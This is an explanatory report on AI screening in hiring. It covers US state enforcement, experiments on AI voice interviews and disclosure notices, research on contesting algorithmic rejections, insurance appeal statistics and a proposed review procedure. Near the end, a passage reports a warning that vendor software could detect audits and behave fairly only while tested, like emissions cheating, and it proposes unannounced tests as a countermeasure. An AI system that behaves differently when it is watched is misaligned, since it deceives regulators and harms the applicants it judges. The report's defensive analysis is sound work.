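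The California Privacy Protection Agency looks better prepared. It shares enforcement with the state's attorney general, takes sworn complaints and can audit companies. In September 2025 its board approved a $1.35 million settlement with the retailer Tractor Supply, the first published case under the state's privacy act to address job applicants' rights, and its staff reported hundreds of investigations and enforcement actions in progress (Privacy World (2025)). The case predates the duties on automated decisions, so it does not show how strictly the agency will interpret the hiring exception. Applicants cannot sue over violations of these rules because the privacy act allows private suits only over certain data breaches.

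For dismissed employees, SB 947 leaves enforcement to California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. That is a small sum for a large employer, but the act makes violations easier to prove. Once the commissioner or a prosecutor shows that an employer used software in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules.

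Applicants in Colorado can still bring discrimination cases themselves, and they may also be able to use the new notices in those cases. The 2026 act confirms that both employers and vendors can be liable under the state's discrimination laws, and it generally voids contracts that would make one pay for the other's discrimination. In *Mobley v. Workday*, thousands of people may lose their place in the case because they cannot show that the software scored them. A Colorado employer will have to tell each rejected applicant what part the software played and keep records of its compliance for three years.

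## Experiments on applicants who are told about AI or given a choice

Most laws so far let employers turn away applicants who refuse AI, so it is hard to learn from these laws how many people would refuse if they could do so safely. Researchers can offer thousands of applicants a safe way to refuse, or tell only some of them about the AI, and compare what they do.

### A choice of interviewer

The largest such experiment took place in the Philippines. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits call-centre staff for large American and European clients. Between March and June 2025, the company received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs. It randomly assigned 40,103 of the 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with an AI voice agent, 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter, and 13,396 to a choice between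 the two.

The AI followed the recruiters' interview guide and could ask follow-up questions. At the start of the call, applicants heard that they were talking to an AI and that a human would make the hiring decision. Applicants who completed either kind of interview then took a language and reasoning test. A recruiter reviewed the interview and test scores and decided whether to make an offer.

| Share of all applicants in the group | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
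|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

Applicants in the AI group were 12% more likely to get an offer and 17% more likely to be in the job a month later. The company's own recruiters had not expected this: 36% of them forecast fewer offers after AI interviews, and only 15% forecast more. The AI was probably more thorough, since half of its interviews covered at least ten of the 14 possible topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a 2026 review of AI recruitment, warns that a fluent conversation can reward a style of talking that has nothing to do with the job. The retention figures count against that here, and Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms* adds that the people hired were no less productive. (Jabarian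 took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended.)

Of the 13,079 people who made a choice, 78% chose the AI. The share was 82% among those who applied online and 69% among those who walked into a recruitment office. Convenience was probably the main reason, because the AI could interview people at any hour, even right after the invitation. Opinions about AI mattered less, and 65% of survey respondents who expected AI to affect them badly at work still chose it. The procedure may also have favoured the AI a little, because the AI called applicants who did not choose in time, so some of them chose while already talking to it.

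### Consent when refusing costs little

People who refused the AI got the same questions and test, and the same pool of recruiters decided on their applications. This is close to the penalty-free alternative that the ICO described. If the two groups without a choice are a guide, refusing still lowered the chance of an offer on average from 9.7% to 8.7%, or by about a tenth. Applicants could not have known this. Under Illinois's video interview law, an applicant who refuses can lose all chance of an offer.

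22% of people wanted a human interviewer when they had a choice, but only about 5% of the AI interviews given without a choice ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI. Some others may have hung up without saying why, but most of those who would have preferred a human apparently went along with the AI. An employer that offers no alternative therefore cannot conclude from few refusals that its applicants are willing.

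An employer can let applicants choose a human interviewer and still keep most of what it saves by using AI. With Philippine wages and the lowest AI price that Jabarian and Henkel consider, an interview costs $2.48 with a recruiter and $1.30 with the AI, excluding the set-up fee. If 22% of applicants chose a human, the average interview would cost about $1.56, and the employer would keep 78% of what it would save by using AI for every interview.

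Applicants can safely refuse an AI interview only if nobody holds the refusal against them. Recruiters in this experiment could tell whether a walk-in applicant had chosen the interviewer or been assigned one, because they had asked for the applicant's choice themselves, but they could not tell for online applicants. People who chose a human scored slightly higher on both tests, so a recruiter who drew conclusions from the choice might have favoured them. Another employer might take a refusal as a sign of a difficult employee. Hiding the choice from whoever makes the hiring decision would prevent either inference.

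Every applicant knew that a human would decide, so the 78% doesn't show that people agree to let AI reject them. Having a human decide seems to matter a great deal. In the hypothetical choices that Wang and colleagues offered to American job seekers, having a human make the final decision instead of AI alone raised a system's chance of being chosen by about 27 percentage points, about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. They also cite a Pew survey in which about two-thirds of Americans did not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions.

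The company did use software to reject some applicants, but outside the experiment. It gave online applicants an "engagement score" based on how much detail they put in their forms, and screened out those below a threshold. This was the part of the process most like the screeners in the lawsuits, and applicants had no choice about it.

The result may not carry over to other jobs either. Jabarian cautions in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best. An applicant for a senior post might well choose differently, because she expects to learn about her future colleagues from the interview.

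### Notice changes how applicants present themselves

An applicant who learns that AI will assess her may also change what she says about herself. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, ran 12 studies with 13,342 participants, most recruited online. Participants who were told that an AI would assess them described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than those who were told that a person would.

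In one study, 1,138 people rated how analytically they approach tasks, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 when they expected a human assessor and 5.85 when they expected an AI, so the shift for an AI was more than twice as large as the shift for a human. Many of them answered again at least four days later for the other kind of assessor. If an employer had required a score of 6, 27% of participants would have passed only when they expected an AI. The researchers chose that threshold themselves, but other thresholds gave similar patterns.

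Goergen and colleagues also ran a study in which people's self-descriptions had consequences, unlike their ratings on a scale. They asked 1,789 people to rank eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them, and the ranking would decide who could join a research pool. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if a person puts them all first, 26 if all last, and 18 if neither kind comes out ahead, so a lower total means a more analytical self-description. The median was 18 among those who expected a person to assess them and 16 among those who expected an algorithm. The effect was small but appeared in several versions of the task.

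Participants thought that an AI would put much more emphasis on analytical attributes than a human would (5.79 against 4.19 out of 7), and this belief seems to have caused the shift. In a later study, the researchers asked some participants to write down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition as well. The median for that group was 21, compared with 19 for others who expected an algorithm and 20 for those who expected a person, so correcting the belief slightly reversed the shift.

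Applicants who believe that AI favours logical people can easily be wrong. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial AI that scores interview transcripts for qualities such as communication, adaptability and composure. For a content creator's job, it scored applicants on building relationships. Someone who played up her logical side and left out a story about winning over a difficult client would have omitted evidence of a quality the AI was scoring.

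This is a problem when applicants are told only that an employer uses AI, because they have to guess what it measures. In an article for managers, *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates’ Behavior* (2025), Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse recommend "radical transparency" about what the AI evaluates. Applicants already tailor their answers to what they guess the criteria are, and those who know somebody in recruitment can guess better. This weakens the objection employers may raise, that applicants would tailor their answers if they knew the criteria.

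Applicants who are not told about AI can still suspect its use and change their behaviour. The researchers surveyed 1,421 applicants who had played assessment games made by the software company Equalture, which had not told them who or what would assess them. On average, the applicants suspected that an algorithm was mostly responsible for the assessment. Those with stronger suspicions tended to report changing their behaviour more, though the correlation was weak (0.12).

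Some employers tell applicants that AI does the first assessment but a human makes the final decision. This reduces the shift but does not remove it. In a study of that wording, the median was 18 for AI alone, 19 for AI followed by a human, and 20 for a human alone.

### Notice and the decision to apply

A greater worry for employers is that notice may drive applicants away. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports a field experiment that varied what 4,562 jobseekers were told about who would match them with employers. Participation was about a quarter lower among those told that AI would do the matching than among those told that a human would, or those told nothing about it. Matching people with employers is not the same as rejecting them, but the difference from the group told nothing suggests that employers could lose applicants by disclosing their use of AI, as in the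 New York example.

Applicants who stay may gain when others leave. The British company had 10,000 applicants for 100 places. If a quarter of them had stayed away, they would have given up their chance of a place, and the average chance for the rest would have risen from 1% to 1.33%.

Notice has less effect on people who have already applied. Avery and colleagues advertised three real technology jobs in the United States in 2024 and received 3,296 applications. The researchers told applicants they had passed the first stage, then randomly varied the next one. Most applicants had to record answers to set questions, without an interviewer, and were told that either AI or the hiring team would assess the recording.

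| Next step | Share of applicants who completed it |
|---|---|
| Confirm that they were still interested | 85% |
| Live online interview with a person | 68% |
| Recorded interview, by audio or video | 40% |

Completion was only 3 percentage points lower when applicants learned that AI, rather than a human, would assess the recording. This difference could easily be due to chance, though the data are also compatible with a drop of six points. The recorded format deterred applicants much more. In a separate survey of 606 people, participants thought recorded interviews were less fair, and they expected more competition because they thought employers invited more applicants to them. If a law requires notice of AI but not of the interview format, applicants may learn about the part that bothers them less.

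Recorded interviews also deterred women more than men. Men and women were about equally likely to continue when they only had to confirm their interest, but women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. This gap did not clearly depend on whether AI or a human would assess the recording. The researchers found no similar gap by race.

*Human-AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, an online experiment by Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, did find that AI itself discouraged women more than men. Participants prepared written job applications and decided whether to submit them under four arrangements: a human evaluator, a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots), or one of two combinations. Fewer people applied when the model was involved, and the drop was larger for women, even when a human also took part. The effect came mainly from people who had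 avoided competition in an earlier task. Perhaps AI deters such people before they apply, and those who have already sent a CV, as in the technology experiment, are less easily put off.

Small changes to job advertisements altered who applied long before AI notices appeared. Andreas Leibbrandt, one of the researchers on the technology experiment, and the economist John List found that equal opportunity statements can discourage minority applicants. But Del Carpio and Fujiwara (2023), in *Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments*, found that gender-neutral language on a Spanish-language technology site drew more women. The effect of an AI notice in an advertisement on different racial groups is therefore hard to predict without a direct test.

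### Whether human recruiters are easier to question

Some of those who stay away may be avoiding a fairer process than the one they prefer. Defenders of screening software can point out that rejected applicants rarely get to argue with a recruiter either. There appear to be no good figures on how often recruiters give applicants their reasons. Even during an interview, questions may not help: in the human-led interviews in the Philippines, applicants who asked more questions were less likely to get an offer. (They may have asked more because they were confused or unsuited to the job.)

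Recruiters at least have reasons that an employer could pass on to applicants. In the Philippine walk-in offices, they wrote a short justification for about 70% of the interviews they scored. The AI in the technology experiment scored each answer from 0 to 5 for named qualities. An employer could see from these scores that an applicant did badly on adaptability, but the applicant could not learn from the score alone which part of her answer had lowered it.

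A recruiter can sincerely explain a score and still leave out something that affected it. Avery and colleagues had professional evaluators and the AI score the same 1,019 interviews. The evaluators' scores varied with the time of day, and a good or bad first answer affected their scores for later answers. A recruiter would probably not mention either influence because she would not be aware of it, so an applicant who questioned her might never find out.

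Software also tends to be more consistent than human evaluators. When four evaluators independently scored the same 100 applicants, the correlation between their scores was 0.66, so an applicant's score depended partly on who assessed her. The AI's scores did not drift during the day. However, Talenteria's software gave identical CVs different scores.

The AI's scores were also at least twice as good as the evaluators' at predicting who would do well in the job market over the next year. Using the AI's scores to choose the shortlist would have put more women and underrepresented minorities on it, by over 10 and 7 percentage points respectively. But more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used the interview platform, so some of these applicants may have found jobs with employers that used the same AI. If so, their high scores may have helped cause the success they predicted.

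The objection is weakest for errors that repeat across employers. A recruiter usually misjudges an applicant at one employer, while a widely used model can make the same mistake at many. Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to three employers, and recruiters wrongly reject 30% of qualified applicants while software wrongly rejects 10%.

| Who screens at the three employers | Wrongful rejections in total | People wrongly rejected by all three |
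|---|---|---|
| Three recruiters who err independently | 900 | 27 |
| One model that treats each person identically everywhere | 300 | 100 |
| Three models that err independently | 300 | 1 |

The shared model makes a third as many mistakes as the recruiters but shuts out almost four times as many people completely. The recruiters would have to be wrong about 46% of the time to shut out as many people. Real differences are smaller because recruiters share some prejudices and employers can set different thresholds for the same software. The excess rejections in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* may be a real example of a shared model shutting people out.

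The last row of the table suggests that employers could avoid much of this harm by using models that make different mistakes, without going back to recruiters. An applicant who wants a second opinion from different software has to know whose software rejected her, and Colorado's new act will at least let her ask.

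## Research on what a person needs to contest a decision

An applicant can know whose software rejected her, and even why, and still be unable to show that it was wrong. In a hypothetical case, an employer rejects everyone who scores below 3.0 out of 5. The software adds 0.1 for each year an applicant spent in a certain job to the 2.7 points she earned for everything else. Her CV lists five years in that job, but the software misreads a date and records one, so she scores 2.8. With the right record, she would have scored 3.2 and got an interview.

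The employer gives "short tenure" as the reason. This is accurate, because the software mistakenly recorded one year for her job and that lowered her score, but she has no way to check it. She may assume that the employer wanted ten years. If she asks what would have changed the result, the employer can truthfully answer that two more years would have been enough. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes how the result would differ if a fact about the person changed, but to her it sounds like career advice. She can be sure of finding the mistake only if she sees the software's record of her CV, with "1 year" beside the job.

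### Recourse and contest

"Two more years" offers the applicant recourse, a way to change a future decision. To contest the rejection she has already received, she has to show that the employer should reverse it. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that someone seeking recourse accepts the rejection as sound and trusts the employer's advice, while someone contesting it suspects an error, which the employer may prefer not to find.

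Recourse, or advice on what to change to get a different decision, is valuable when the rejection was right. An applicant who really had one year's experience could use the advice to plan her career. Even then, a counterfactual may be true but impossible to act on, such as "you would have passed if you were three years younger". A counterfactual also doesn't explain how to make the change, and it may be out of date if the vendor has since released a new model.

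The advice is harmful to the applicant with five years' experience. She might spend two years gaining experience she already has, then be rejected again because the software still misreads the date.

### The legal starting point

The law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban made the main legal case for a right to contest AI decisions in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). They argued that the United States should give individuals such a right, modelled on due process, the principle that a government must give people notice and a fair hearing before taking something from them. They classified rights to contest by whether the law sets detailed rules or a general standard, and by whether it provides only a procedure or also substantive rights.

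A purely procedural right might let the applicant send a letter and get a reply. With a substantive right, she could insist that the employer reverse a rejection based on a wrong record. A detailed rule might give the employer ten days to answer, while a general standard might require only a "timely" answer.

The GDPR lets people contest certain automated decisions, but Kaminski and Urban found this right "barely articulated" (quoted in Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026, *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*). Three papers from 2026 try to work out what information a person needs to use such a right.

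### When a decision is wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues separate three decisions that are easy to confuse. Their examples are mostly about loans, but the definitions also fit hiring:

- The employer would like to accept people who would do the job well. If *y* is 1 for those people and 0 for everyone else, the ideal decision is simply *y*.
- Nobody can observe *y* in advance. The best available decision is to accept someone if *p*(*x*), the true probability of doing well given the correct facts *x*, is above a threshold.
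- The employer knows neither the true probability nor, necessarily, the correct facts. Its actual decision uses a model's estimate of the probability and whatever facts the software recorded.

A decision is "normatively contestable" if it differs from the first of these and "epistemically contestable" if it differs from the second. An employer that rejects someone who would have done well has made a normative error, even if all the evidence pointed the other way. The applicant in the example has an epistemic complaint, because the model, even if it is excellent, evaluated someone with one year's experience.

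Both definitions hold the employer to its own standards. The applicant does not have to argue that tenure is a bad criterion or that 3.0 is too high, which makes her case easier to win. But the definitions don't help someone who objects that the criterion itself is unfair, because Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out ethical objections, including discrimination.

### Why a suspicious explanation is not enough

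Freiesleben and colleagues proved that, for three common explanation methods, a conflict between the explanation and common sense shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near the person's case, even if the person's common sense is right. It doesn't show that the decision in their own case was wrong, though people often hope it will.

Their first example concerns counterfactuals. In a slightly adapted version, each person's true chance of success equals a measurement *x* between 0 and 1, and the threshold for acceptance is 0.5. A faulty model estimates 2*x* for everyone below 0.5. It rejects a person at 0.2, whose estimate is 0.4, but accepts someone at 0.26, whose estimate is 0.52. The rejected person can fairly complain that the model treated two very similar people differently, but her rejection was correct and the model's mistake was accepting the other person.

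The second method, LIME, approximates the model with a simpler one around a person's data to estimate which facts raise or lower the score. If longer tenure appeared to lower scores, an applicant would have good reason to distrust them. But a wrong score can still fall on the correct side of the threshold, so the model might still decide every similar case correctly. The third method, Anchors, looks for a condition that almost guarantees the result, such as "less than two years in the last job". An applicant may think her qualifications should outweigh it, but again this shows at most that the model decides some similar case wrongly.

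A further weakness of all three methods in the worked example is that they examine how the model treats people with about one year's tenure, because that is what the software recorded for the applicant. They could describe the model perfectly without revealing that the applicant belongs in a different group.

### Evidence that could reverse a rejection

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence instead. One is disagreement between equally accurate models. Developers make arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers it starts from, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose a vendor trains 100 such models, and 70 reject an applicant while 30 accept her. Either the 70 or the 30 are wrong about her, so a model drawn at random from the 100 has at least a 30% chance of misjudging her.

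This is a good reason for a person to look at her application, but it does not show that the rejection was wrong. The calculation also assumes that the recorded facts are correct. In the worked example, all 100 models might reject the applicant based on the recorded "1 year", and their agreement would make a bad decision look reliable.

The second kind of evidence, incorrect data, fits her case. She has to prove that she held the job for five years and that the correction changes the result. Freiesleben and colleagues propose letting people see the data used about them and test a limited number of alternatives on the model. She could enter five years and get a score of 3.2, which the employer could hardly dismiss without doubting its own software. Correcting an error would not always change the result, though. If she had earned only 2.4 points for everything else, the corrected score would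 be 2.9, and she would still fail.

The third kind is evidence that the software never considered. Another applicant might really have left a job after one year, but because the office closed. The software would record the short tenure correctly but have no field for the reason. British students made a similar complaint in 2020 about an algorithm that set their exam grades. Their signs read, "Your algorithm does not know me," according to *From Stem to Stern* (2024).

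Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using more evidence cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the predictions make the best possible use of that evidence. But an employer is unlikely to have a model that can correctly infer what an office closure implies about an applicant, so the applicant has to persuade a person, who may weigh the new information badly.

### Which complaints a counterfactual can support

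Huang and Grote are more optimistic about counterfactuals, partly because they set a lower standard for contestability. They distinguish evidence that should trigger a review from evidence that should overturn the decision, and consider the first kind enough to make a decision contestable.

By that standard, a single counterfactual can be strong evidence of discrimination. If an applicant learns that she would have got an interview had she been white, with everything else unchanged, she has a basis for demanding a review. In other cases, a person needs more information. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for service jobs with employers that used personality tests. He could use the fact that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he would also have to show that his illness caused the low result and was not relevant to the work.

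The right counterfactual is hard to get because many can be true at once, and those that help with recourse are rarely the ones that help someone contest a decision. Recourse depends on things people can change, such as their qualifications, while discrimination claims usually concern things they can't easily change, such as race or age. Testing these characteristics separately can also miss discrimination, since a model might treat white women and Black men fairly but reject Black women. Checking every combination takes seven tests for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

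An employer that chooses which counterfactual to provide can pick one that does not reveal an error. In the worked example, it could truthfully say that a certificate worth 0.2 points would have been enough, without mentioning tenure. Even if it did mention tenure, the applicant might not notice the error if told she needed "two more years". She would notice it if told she needed "three years in the job", because she knows she had five.

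Huang and Grote discuss a similar case, in which a bank rejects a mortgage application because it has recorded the applicant's debt-to-income ratio incorrectly. They conclude that the easiest way to find such errors is to ask people to confirm their data. When people contest a decision on other grounds, Huang and Grote would let them choose several counterfactuals to test, with help from a case worker who understands the model and the law.

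### Evidentiary rights and 168 legal cases

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes a more detailed right to test the software. He argues that a challenge can fail at five points: people get no explanation, they cannot check the explanation they get, they have nowhere to appeal, the appeal has no clear standards, or winning changes nothing. Most explanation rules address only the first. An applicant told "short tenure" has an explanation but cannot check it.

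Stewart examined 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, 39 of them about employment. He recorded whether the people bringing each case had obtained evidence about how the system behaved, and whether they won a judgment, a substantial settlement or a similar result.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
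| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among the finished cases, 93% of those with some access succeeded, compared with 9% of those without. A detailed explanation did not seem to make up for a lack of evidence, as all four cases in which people received only an explanation failed. The six cases that failed despite full access all concerned online platforms. Stewart attributes these failures to a US law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

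These figures do not show that access causes success. Lawyers avoid cases they cannot prove, and Stewart accepts that this selection probably explains much of the gap. His coding may widen the gap further, because in borderline cases he recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system, so a strong case was more likely to count as one with access. He coded every case himself, and the number of finished cases without access is 11 in one table and 13 in another. Many of the successful cases were brought by government agencies or campaign groups and ended in money or a change of policy, so they are weak evidence of whether one applicant could get one rejection reversed.

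Under Stewart's proposal, a rejected person would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the software and could try up to 50 altered applications. She would see how the score changed, but not the model's code or training data. If a change that should not matter turned a rejection into a pass, the employer would have to justify the difference on appeal.

Stewart's example is Maria, a 58-year-old engineer who scores 0.42 against a threshold of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71, which suggests that the software penalises age. She also replaces two older technologies on her CV with newer ones and gets 0.69, but this is weaker evidence because an employer can fairly reply that the newer technologies are different skills. Stewart leaves such disputes to whoever hears the appeal.

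Testing might not help the applicant whose date was misread. If she uploaded the same CV, the software would presumably misread it again and return 2.8. She might find the error by writing the date differently, one of the tests Stewart suggests for hiring, but seeing the record would be quicker. If the software gives identical CVs different scores, as Talenteria's did, she would also need to repeat each test to tell whether her change or random variation had altered the score.

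### Where the three papers disagree

The papers agree that an explanation alone is rarely enough, but they disagree about what should follow from a suspicious result. For Stewart, Maria's graduation-year test puts the burden on the employer. Huang and Grote would probably accept it as a reason for a review. Under Freiesleben and colleagues' definitions, the result alone would not show that she should have passed, although they recognise discrimination as a separate ground. A sensible procedure can set a low standard for getting a review and a higher one for reversing the decision.

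They also differ about employers' motives. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that both sides want an accurate decision, since an employer benefits from finding a good candidate it wrongly rejected. Huang and Grote expect the employer to resist. An employer's willingness probably depends on how many good candidates remain. An employer struggling to fill a post has reason to welcome the correction, but one with 100 applicants for each place can ignore the error and still hire well.

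| What the applicant receives | What she can do with it |
|---|---|
| "Short tenure" | Guess what the employer wanted |
| "Two more years would have passed" | Plan for a future application |
| A record showing "1 year" | Show that the software used a false fact |
| A new score of 3.2 with five years entered | Show that the false fact changed the result |

### Feeling fairly treated and getting errors corrected

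Experiments on appeals have mostly measured whether people feel fairly treated. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, tested several ways of appealing against a social media platform's automated decisions. Compared with having no appeal, none of them made people feel more in control or see the decisions as fairer or more trustworthy. In their appeals, participants disputed the decision, the use of automation and the platform's inconsistency.

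In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues (2023) studied how 267 people responded to an imaginary loan application. Explanations made participants feel better informed, and being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reasonably concludes that human involvement alone may not be enough. In the study by Wang and colleagues, American job seekers placed a high value on human decisions, but they were choosing between hiring systems rather than rating the fairness of one.

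The two appeal experiments may have had different results because one concerned social media and the other loans, or because people react differently to writing an appeal than to reading about one. Neither measured whether appeals corrected mistakes. The applicant in the worked example might feel respected after a polite review that leaves "1 year" in place and resent a curt email that invites her to an interview, even though the email would help her more.

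Explanations can also affect the people who review decisions. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2023), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that explanations changed how fair people thought an AI's recommendations were, and that these perceptions were related to how often people followed the recommendations. But the explanations did not help people tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. A reviewer who thinks "short tenure" is a reasonable ground for rejection may therefore be more willing to approve a rejection based on a false record.

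More specific warnings may work better. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions without AI, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus information about bias. The information about bias made decisions fairer. However, the study was small, and the researchers generated the bias information with random numbers. They tested how people respond to such information, not whether an employer could produce accurate warnings about its own software.

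There is less research on what people want when they contest a decision. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, studied this for software that detects illegal holiday rentals. A similar study of rejected job applicants would be useful, especially if researchers planted errors and counted how many applicants found them and got them corrected.

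### How often people appeal and win

Good figures on appeals exist for American health insurance but not for hiring. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers insurance bought through the federal website HealthCare.gov. Insurers denied about 85 million claims for in-network care, and patients appealed about 263,000 of those denials, or three in every thousand. Insurers upheld about two-thirds of the denials that patients appealed.

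People who appealed under Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to government-run health insurance for older and disabled people, did much better than those in HealthCare.gov plans. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), 11.5% of refusals to approve care in advance were appealed, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those. Appeals therefore changed about 9% of all refusals, compared with roughly 0.1% in the HealthCare.gov plans. The Medicare Advantage patients were still waiting for approval, whereas the HealthCare.gov claims were for care already given. People may appeal more readily when an appeal could still get them the care, though the two groups also differ in other ways.

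People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the high success rate does not mean that insurers were wrong in 80% of all refusals. KFF adds that some of the original requests may have lacked documents the insurer needed. Those cases are the closest parallel to hiring, where an applicant might win an appeal by supplying a date that the software had misread.

Many patients do not know their rights. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure. Job applicants may appeal even less often, because they can apply elsewhere and may fear being labelled difficult. They also have no equivalent of a doctor who has already said the patient needs the treatment. But AI tools could make appeals easy to write, as KFF expects in health insurance, so employers should not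 assume that few applicants will appeal.

Success rates are harder to transfer. Insurers can pay every valid claim, but an employer with one vacancy cannot hire everyone it wrongly rejected.

### Trade secrets and gaming

Protecting trade secrets, which employers and vendors may raise as an objection, is a weak reason to withhold the record. The applicant already knows where she worked and for how long, and seeing "1 year" does not tell her how the software weighs it.

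The objection is stronger against repeated testing. In the worked example, she could enter one year and five years, get 2.8 and 3.2, and work out that each year is worth 0.1 points. If a score adds up points for ten facts, anyone could recover the formula with 11 tests. Stewart argues that 50 tests would reveal very little of a complex model, which is probably true, but many screeners may be simple. Huang and Grote also warn that people could use counterfactuals to reconstruct a model or infer private information. A vendor could reduce the risk by returning only "pass" or "fail", or by letting an independent tester run the software. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a regulator or court can also examine a claimed secret without showing it to the applicant.

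The second worry is that applicants would game the criteria. Freiesleben and colleagues' definitions help separate gaming from legitimate changes. With recourse, an applicant becomes more suitable and her score rises. With a successful contest, her score rises to reflect how suitable she already was. With gaming, only the score changes. Correcting one year of experience to five is not gaming if she can prove it, and an employer can ask for a reference or payslip.

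Testing different wordings is riskier, because an applicant could learn which phrases raise her score and use them at other companies with the same vendor. Huang and Grote note that privileged people are often better able to do this, so openness could increase inequality. Stewart replies that Americans have tested landlords for discrimination since 1968 by sending matched applicants, without widespread gaming. But a job applicant benefits directly from learning what works, unlike those testers, who do not want the home.

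Stewart warns that a vendor could design its software to behave fairly when it detects a test and differently with real applicants, much as carmakers cheated on emissions tests. He proposes that regulators run unannounced tests and require vendors to log any difference between how the software behaves in tests and in real use.

### The cost of review and deference to the score

The table shows the estimated cost of reviews for the British company with 9,900 rejected applicants. The calculations use the two insurance appeal rates and Stewart's estimate that about 4% of credit users dispute their credit reports each year.

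| Share of rejected applicants who contest | Reviews | Time at 30 minutes each | Time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 30 | 15 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 4% | 396 | 198 hours | 33 hours |
| 11.5% | 1,139 | 569 hours | 95 hours |

At half an hour each, reviews would take longer than the 333 hours needed to read every application if more than about 7% of rejected applicants asked for one. But many reviews could be short. To check a disputed date, the reviewer compares the record with the CV, corrects any error in the record and reruns the software. If the new score is still below 3.0 and the applicant has raised no other ground, the review can end.

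Employers could also prevent many disputes by asking every applicant to confirm the recorded facts before scoring. This adds little work for the employer, although applicants would spend a few more minutes on each application. *Contestability on the Margins* suggests reducing the work another way, by having software ask for more information when a case is close to the threshold. An applicant who scored 2.8 would then get a question about her tenure instead of a rejection.

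Human reviewers may defer to the score. A reviewer who starts with "2.8, short tenure" can confirm that the software followed its rules and still miss the error. To make this less likely, the employer could hide the score until the reviewer has read the CV and written down a judgement. It could also add applications with known errors to the queue. If a reviewer approves 19 out of 20 of these, the employer knows that the review isn't working.

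### A workable procedure

For the applicant in the example, a procedure needs six parts:

1. She knows about the decision. The employer tells her that software scored her, that the score contributed to the rejection, and how to contest it.
2. She gets the record without having to ask. It lists the facts the software took from her application, including "1 year", along with her score and the cut-off.
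3. The employer publishes the grounds for a review. They should at least include wrong data, relevant evidence the software did not consider, and signs of discrimination. She needs only a plausible reason to get a review, and a correction that takes her above 3.0 should normally reverse the rejection.
4. An independent reviewer decides. This person had no part in the original decision, can see her CV and has the authority to override the score. Applicants with harder cases may need an adviser of their own. For *Humans in the Contestability Loop* (2026), researchers designed software with social counsellors to help them understand and contest a welfare-fraud system's decisions, and unions or job centres could play a similar role in hiring.
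5. Both sides have a deadline. She might get five working days to respond and the employer another five to decide, before it closes the shortlist.
6. A successful challenge leads to a remedy. At the screening stage, the employer can often add her to the interviews without removing anyone else. If it has already filled the job, it could offer her an interview for the next similar vacancy. Abiri argues that remedies should fix the rules as well as the individual result, so the vendor should also correct the date-reading fault and check which other applicants it affected.
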